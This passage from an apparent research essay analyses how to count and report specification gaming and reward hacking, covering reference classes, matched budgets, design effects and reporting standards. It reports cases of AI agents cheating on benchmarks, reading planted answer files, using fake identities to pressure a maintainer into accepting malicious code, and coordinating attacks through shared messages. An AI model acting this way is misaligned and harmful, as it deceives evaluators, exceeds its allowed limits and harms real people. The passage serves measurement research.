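Splitting the results into groups doesn't automatically settle the comparison. The groups of 10 are small, and an optimizer that games 10 percent of runs would still have a 35 percent chance of producing 10 clean ones. It also matters why the specifications differ. If B's users tightened their specifications because early runs kept gaming them, then comparing the optimizers only on equally tight specifications leaves out part of what B is like to work with. Another split could also reverse the order again. For example, some loose specifications may have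 exploits that take one action, while others have exploits that take a hundred.

### Which group does a run belong to?

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), says it arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that versions of the problem arise not only for frequentists, who define probability as a rate within some class of cases, but also under other interpretations, including the subjectivist one, which defines probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a researcher can't avoid the problem by calling the rate a personal estimate.

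Suppose a laboratory is about to evolve a controller for a walking robot. The run belongs to several classes, including all evolutionary runs, runs with elitism, runs in the same simulator, runs with a hand-written fitness function and runs by that laboratory. Each class may have a different rate of gaming. The narrowest class describes the run best, but it may contain few earlier runs or none.

The boundaries between paradigms are also uncertain. Salimans and colleagues present evolution strategies as an alternative to reinforcement learning methods such as policy gradients. Such and colleagues group them with the gradient-based methods, because an evolution strategy estimates which direction in weight space improves the score, and describe only their genetic algorithm as truly gradient-free. Suppose, as an invented example, that specification gaming occurs in 20 of 100 genetic algorithm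 runs, 2 of 100 evolution strategy runs and 15 of 100 policy-gradient runs. The two evolutionary methods together then have a rate of 11 percent, below the 15 percent for policy gradients. Counting evolution strategies as gradient-based reverses the comparison, with a rate of 20 percent for gradient-free methods and 8.5 percent for gradient-based ones.

In the humanoid experiment, controllers trained with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method, were less robust than the evolution strategy's but more robust than the genetic algorithm's. If robustness affects which exploits an optimizer keeps, "evolution" is a poor category for predicting gaming, because the two evolutionary methods differ from each other in robustness more than either differs from TRPO.

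A claim that evolution games specifications more than reinforcement learning does therefore has no definite meaning until somebody adds which algorithms, which specifications, how much search and how to weight them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when people make many predictions at once, scale helps to mitigate the reference class problem and purely statistical tools can efficiently minimize it, although they can't solve it for an individual case. By that argument, a record of thousands of runs, with their settings and specifications, could support useful predictions across many future runs, but it would help much less with predicting the next run of a frontier language model.

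### The same specifications and equal budgets

Experiments are the best way to address these problems. Researchers can run both optimizers on the same specifications with equal budgets, as Qiu and colleagues did on one reward. They can also plant known exploits and count how often each optimizer uses one when it has the opportunity, as Roth and colleagues do with finished language models. Using the same specifications gives both optimizers the same exploits and removes Simpson's paradox. Planting an exploit guarantees that at least one exists, and recording its use with software makes noticing it nearly certain. The experiment then measures the product of discovery and amplification, which is what a comparison of optimizers should measure.

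With enough runs, such an experiment supports a causal claim. If A games the specification in 10 percent of runs and B does so in 30 percent, switching from B to A on those specifications, with that budget, lowers the rate by 20 percentage points. A developer who faces a similar choice can use that figure even though it doesn't describe evolution in general. Objections about reference classes don't undermine the figure, because the experimenters chose the class and stated it.

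The result still depends on how the experimenters measured the budget. Salimans and colleagues' method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a policy-gradient method, to match A3C's final performance on most Atari games. But it needed roughly a third of the computation for a given amount of data, because it doesn't calculate gradients through the network or train a second network to predict rewards. Suppose two such optimizers are equally likely to find a one-in-a-million exploit in any episode. If each runs for a million episodes, both have a 63 percent chance of finding it. If they get equal computation instead, which is also a correct way to match budgets, the one that needs less computation per episode runs for 3 million episodes and its chance rises to 95 percent.

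Existing comparisons are often uneven. Such and colleagues gave their genetic algorithm a billion frames of each game, but compared it with published results for DQN, another reinforcement learning method, from 200 million frames. DQN takes 7 to 10 days to run those frames, while the genetic algorithm takes hours to run its billion. Such and colleagues also chose their settings from 36 candidates tested on six games. That would take at least 216 preliminary runs, one per setting and game, compared with 65 runs for the main Atari scores. It isn't obvious whether a matched budget should include preliminary runs.

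The choice of planted exploit matters at least as much. In one experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the answer to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty, ranging from a file whose location was in the prompt to an encrypted file deep among decoys. Each model played 30 trajectories per level. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 used the file every time at the easiest level and never at the others. Their average over the six levels is 17 percent, which doesn't describe either model at any level. For the other three models, the rate also fell as the file became harder to find. In a separate experiment, making the game itself harder generally raised the rate.

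The count per opportunity also assumes that both optimizers have the same opportunity. Suppose the exploit is to type "cat answer.txt", which displays the answer file. A language model has seen many such commands before reinforcement learning begins. A newly initialized network that chooses among 30 keys at random would type those 14 characters about once in $5 \times 10^{20}$ attempts. The exploit exists for both, but in practice only the language model could use it. Roth and colleagues' method also requires an environment without other bugs, because the software records only the planted ones. An optimizer that ignored the file and found an unknown flaw in the game would count as clean.

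Experimenters can reduce these dependencies by testing several budgets, several ways of measuring them and many kinds of exploit. If A games less than B in every combination tested, A has the lower rate however those combinations are weighted. If the order changes between combinations, any overall ranking depends on the weights, but a developer with a particular task can still use the individual results.

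## Which unit should a figure use, and what should be reported with it?

The right unit depends on the claim. If a company plans to use a finished model on 5,000 support tickets a week and wants to know how many the model will game, it needs a rate per episode, because each ticket is one attempt by the same fixed policy. A rate of 2 percent means about 100 gamed tickets a week, if the test had a similar mix of tickets. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this unit for the share of attempts at cybersecurity tasks in which a model tried to cheat.

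A developer about to start a training run needs a rate per run. If gaming takes over the run, the developer has to fix the reward and train again, whether the model gamed 30 percent of the episodes or 90 percent. If gaming took over 3 of 20 earlier runs of 2,000 steps, 15 percent is a sensible first estimate for another run of that length but a poor one for a run of 20,000 steps, so a report should state the number of training steps with the rate.

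Someone who maintains a suite of tasks should count environments, because each faulty task needs repair only once, however many models exploit it. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its old evaluations and found that several models had exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks of a 15-task cybersecurity benchmark. An audit like this also has to report its search effort, because more attempts may reveal exploits in other tasks.

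The rate per episode and the rate per environment are the same when each task gets one attempt. CAISI gave o4-mini one attempt at each of 498 software bugs, and on 5 of them the model passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, which is 1 percent by either measure. With more attempts per task, the two rates would probably differ.

Researchers who want to know how often designers write faulty rewards should count reward specifications in their original versions. Each specification is one piece of a designer's work, no matter how many tasks share it.

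A developer choosing between two learning rates for one optimizer should plot gaming against optimization pressure for both, since one may be safer in short runs and the other in long ones. Comparing different optimizers requires a matched design, and the researchers should report the gaming rate in several units so readers can use the one that fits their decision.

### One incident, several counts

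AISI's *Incident Report* gives counts at several levels for a cybersecurity challenge that AI agents attempted 122 times in July 2026, with access to the open internet. In 10 of those attempts, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single attempt.

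| What to count | Fraction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8 percent |
| Attempts by Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21 percent |
| Attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3 percent |
| Attempts by the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0 percent |
| Models with at least one case | 2 of 7 | 29 percent |

The 8 percent depends on how many attempts AISI gave each model. The 21 percent is a better starting estimate for another attempt by Mythos 5 at the same challenge. Dividing 19 by 122 gives an average of 0.16 actions per attempt, which is easy to mistake for a 16 percent chance of an incident. The most serious actions failed, so not all the actions would count as gaming under a definition that requires a high score, but the counting problem is the same.

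The attempts also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The same problem arose on a much larger scale that month, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 700 agents joined the attack with the help of a shared message board. A researcher could count them as 700 cases or as one.

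### Why episodes from one run are not independent evidence

Even when agents can't communicate, episodes from the same training run tend to resemble each other. They share a random seed and a training history, and if training has reinforced an exploit, they probably share that too. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* discusses a similar problem with laboratory animals. If researchers take two blood samples from each of 20 rats, they have 40 samples but still only 20 rats.

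The design effect measures how much information is lost this way. Let m be the number of episodes per run, and r the correlation between two episodes from the same run. If the overall gaming rate is p and one episode contains gaming, the chance that another episode from the same run does too is $p + r(1-p)$. With p at 20 percent and r at 0.5, that chance is 60 percent.

For k runs of m episodes each, the variance of the estimated rate is

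$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{km}\,\left[1+(m-1)r\right].$$

The fraction is the variance for km independent episodes, and the part in square brackets is the design effect. The 1 comes from each episode's own variance, and (m − 1)r comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 episodes in the run. Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would carry the same information.

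For 10 runs of 1,000 episodes with r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5. The 10,000 episodes therefore carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. If gaming occurred in 20 percent of them, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. A calculation that ignored the correlation would give 0.8 points.

| Runs | Episodes from each run | Total episodes | Equivalent independent episodes |
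|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |

Collecting more episodes from the same 10 runs hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent episodes can't exceed the number of runs divided by r, the correlation between episodes from the same run. Taking 100 episodes from each of 100 runs gives about ten times as much information as taking 1,000 from each of 10.

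The correlation varies between studies. Of the ten finished CoastRunners agents in the invented boat example, six always circle and four never do, so r is 1 and any number of test episodes counts as only 10 observations. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations of this kind are between 0 and 0.20 in practice. Gaming could easily have a higher correlation, because training makes a successful exploit more common within a run. Researchers should publish r as well as the design effect. The design effect depends on m, so design effects "do not translate easily to other settings" (*Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*).

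For a claim about one finished model, the training run is fixed, but attempts at the same or related tasks can still be correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such correlation on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error about three times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the questions provide roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

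Corrected standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual correction. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false positives 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent. The 18-point margin from 10 runs is therefore probably still too small.

Runs can also be correlated. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) drew on 125 runs, in which 25 separately pretrained language models were each fine-tuned five times. The paper kept only one run per pretrained model so that the remaining 25 would be independent. A laboratory that starts 10 reinforcement learning runs from one pretrained model can use all 10 for a claim about that model, but it has a sample of one for a claim about pretrained models in general.

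### The minimum a report should give

Biologists already have reporting standards for this problem. *Reporting animal research*, a guide to the ARRIVE guidelines for animal experiments, includes an example in which n is the number of animals. The example also gives the number of measurements per brain slice and the maximum number of slices per animal, so readers can see how the data are grouped.

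A report on specification gaming should give counts at every level, the threshold for counting a run as gamed, the search effort, the detection method and any excluded runs. The table gives these details for an invented study in which a laboratory trains a language model on 40 programming tasks.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Episodes | Gaming in 6,000 of 50,000 (12 percent) |
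| Training runs | Gaming in 3 of 10 (30 percent), with 2,000 gamed episodes in each of the 3 |
| Environments | Gaming on 30 of 40 tasks (75 percent) |
| Reward specifications | Gaming under 1 of 2 (50 percent); this rule, "all unit tests pass", scored 35 of the tasks |
| Threshold for a gamed run | Gaming in at least 10 percent of episodes for five steps in a row; the 3 runs first met this at steps 20, 30 and 40 |
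| Search effort | 100 steps of 50 episodes per run, or 1,250 attempts per task across all runs; no instruction to look for exploits |
| Detection | A language model read every episode and flagged 6,000; people checked 200 flagged episodes (190 were gaming) and 200 unflagged ones (2 were gaming) |
| Exclusions | 2 of the 12 runs started, both of which stopped at step 15 when a server failed |

Readers can use these entries to estimate the effective sample size and correct the count for detection errors. The gaming is so concentrated in three runs that r is about one third, so the 50,000 episodes provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. If 95 percent of the flagged episodes are real cases and 1 percent of the 44,000 unflagged episodes are missed cases, there are 5,700 real cases among the flagged episodes and 440 among the unflagged ones. The corrected rate is then 12.3 percent,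 close to the published one. But the 1 percent comes from 2 cases in a sample of 200, which is compatible with anywhere from about 50 to 1,600 missed cases.

The rate per run also depends on how the two excluded runs would have turned out. It would be 3 in 12, or 25 percent, if neither would have become gamed, and 5 in 12, or 42 percent, if both would have. The excluded runs' clean logs are weak evidence either way, because both stopped before any gamed run had reached the threshold.

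People who read only the episodes a monitor flags can't estimate how many cases it missed, so random checks of unflagged episodes are important. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR used a monitor to score 2,752 of its past queries to o3 for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. Ten is a small sample, and even if all 10 were clean, a quarter of the rest could still involve gaming. AISI checked its monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but it still treats its results as lower bounds.

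The report should also state whether the figure includes failed attempts. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks but attempts were much more common. On one benchmark, for example, models often tried to guess the secret string that would solve a challenge but never succeeded.

Excluding attempts can unintentionally change a rate. When METR tested how o3 responded to different instructions, OpenAI's systems occasionally flagged a prompt as a policy violation, and METR reran it. METR points out that this may have happened more often when o3 was reward hacking, which would make the published rates too low. CAISI suggests that evaluators can discard gamed attempts when they are rare and count them as failures when they are common. Either approach can work for measuring a model's abilities, but if evaluators don't report how many attempts they discarded,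 readers can't tell a test with no gaming from one where the evaluators removed it.

### Recovering denominators for older work

For older studies, researchers could try to recover the missing denominators with a survey. They would go through, say, ten years of evolutionary computation conferences, list every paper that reports training something on a stated objective, and draw a random sample from that list, whether or not the papers mention gaming. This avoids the main problem with the catalogs, which include a study only because something odd happened in it.

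Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, did something similar with published animal experiments from 2011 to 2016. They found that 22 percent had replicated the correct unit, 46 percent had treated dependent observations as independent, and 32 percent didn't give enough information to judge. Papers on older optimizers probably have similar gaps, so the surveyors would also have to ask their authors about all their runs, including pilots and failures.

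Asking for logs is better than relying on memory. For *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, researchers identified all the individually randomised trials that one research group at the University of Southampton had run since 2005/6 and asked the lead investigators for the data. They left out feasibility studies, but a survey of gaming should include pilot runs, because designers often discover faulty rewards during them.

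Suppose the surveyors sample 200 papers and 120 teams reply, reporting 6,000 runs, of which 180 (3 percent) were gamed. But runs from the same study are correlated. If each study has 50 runs and the correlation between them is 0.2, the 6,000 runs carry about as much information as 560 independent ones.

If teams have to rely on memory, the rate also depends on which runs they remember. Let G be the true rate, a the share of gamed runs that teams remember and b the share of clean runs that they remember. Then

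$$\text{reported rate} = \frac{aG}{aG+b(1-G)}.$$

Forgetting doesn't bias the surveyed rate if a and b are equal. But suppose the true rate is 5 percent, and teams remember 80 percent of the gamed runs and 40 percent of the clean ones, perhaps because a robot that cheats is more memorable. The surveyed rate would then be 9.5 percent. If they remember only 30 percent of the gamed runs, because they fixed most of the bugs in an afternoon, and 60 percent of the clean ones, it would be 2.6 percent. Either pattern is plausible, so the surveyors couldn't correct the rate without some logs to compare with the answers.

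Selective reporting can also raise or lower the rate. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that some reinforcement learning papers reported the average of only their best runs. Suppose a team does 20 runs, two of them gamed, so the true rate is 10 percent, and publishes the five with the highest scores. If nobody noticed the gaming and the exploit scores well, both gamed runs will probably be among the five, for a rate of 40 percent. If the team noticed and removed the gamed runs, the published rate is zero. The survey therefore has to cover all 20 runs.

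The 80 teams that didn't reply could also change the rate. Assuming they had 50 runs each, the rate across all 200 studies would be 1.8 percent if they had no gaming and 4.2 percent if they had twice the rate of the teams that replied. A sample of published papers would also miss projects that researchers abandoned because the optimizer kept gaming the objective. Asking the teams about their abandoned projects would recover some of these, but not those of researchers who never published.

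The surveyors could check some of the answers by rerunning a random subset of the studies whose code survives. They would need the original reward and training length, and several new random seeds. If gaming turned up much more often than the authors remembered, the survey's rate would probably be too low, because the authors had forgotten cases or nobody had noticed them at the time.
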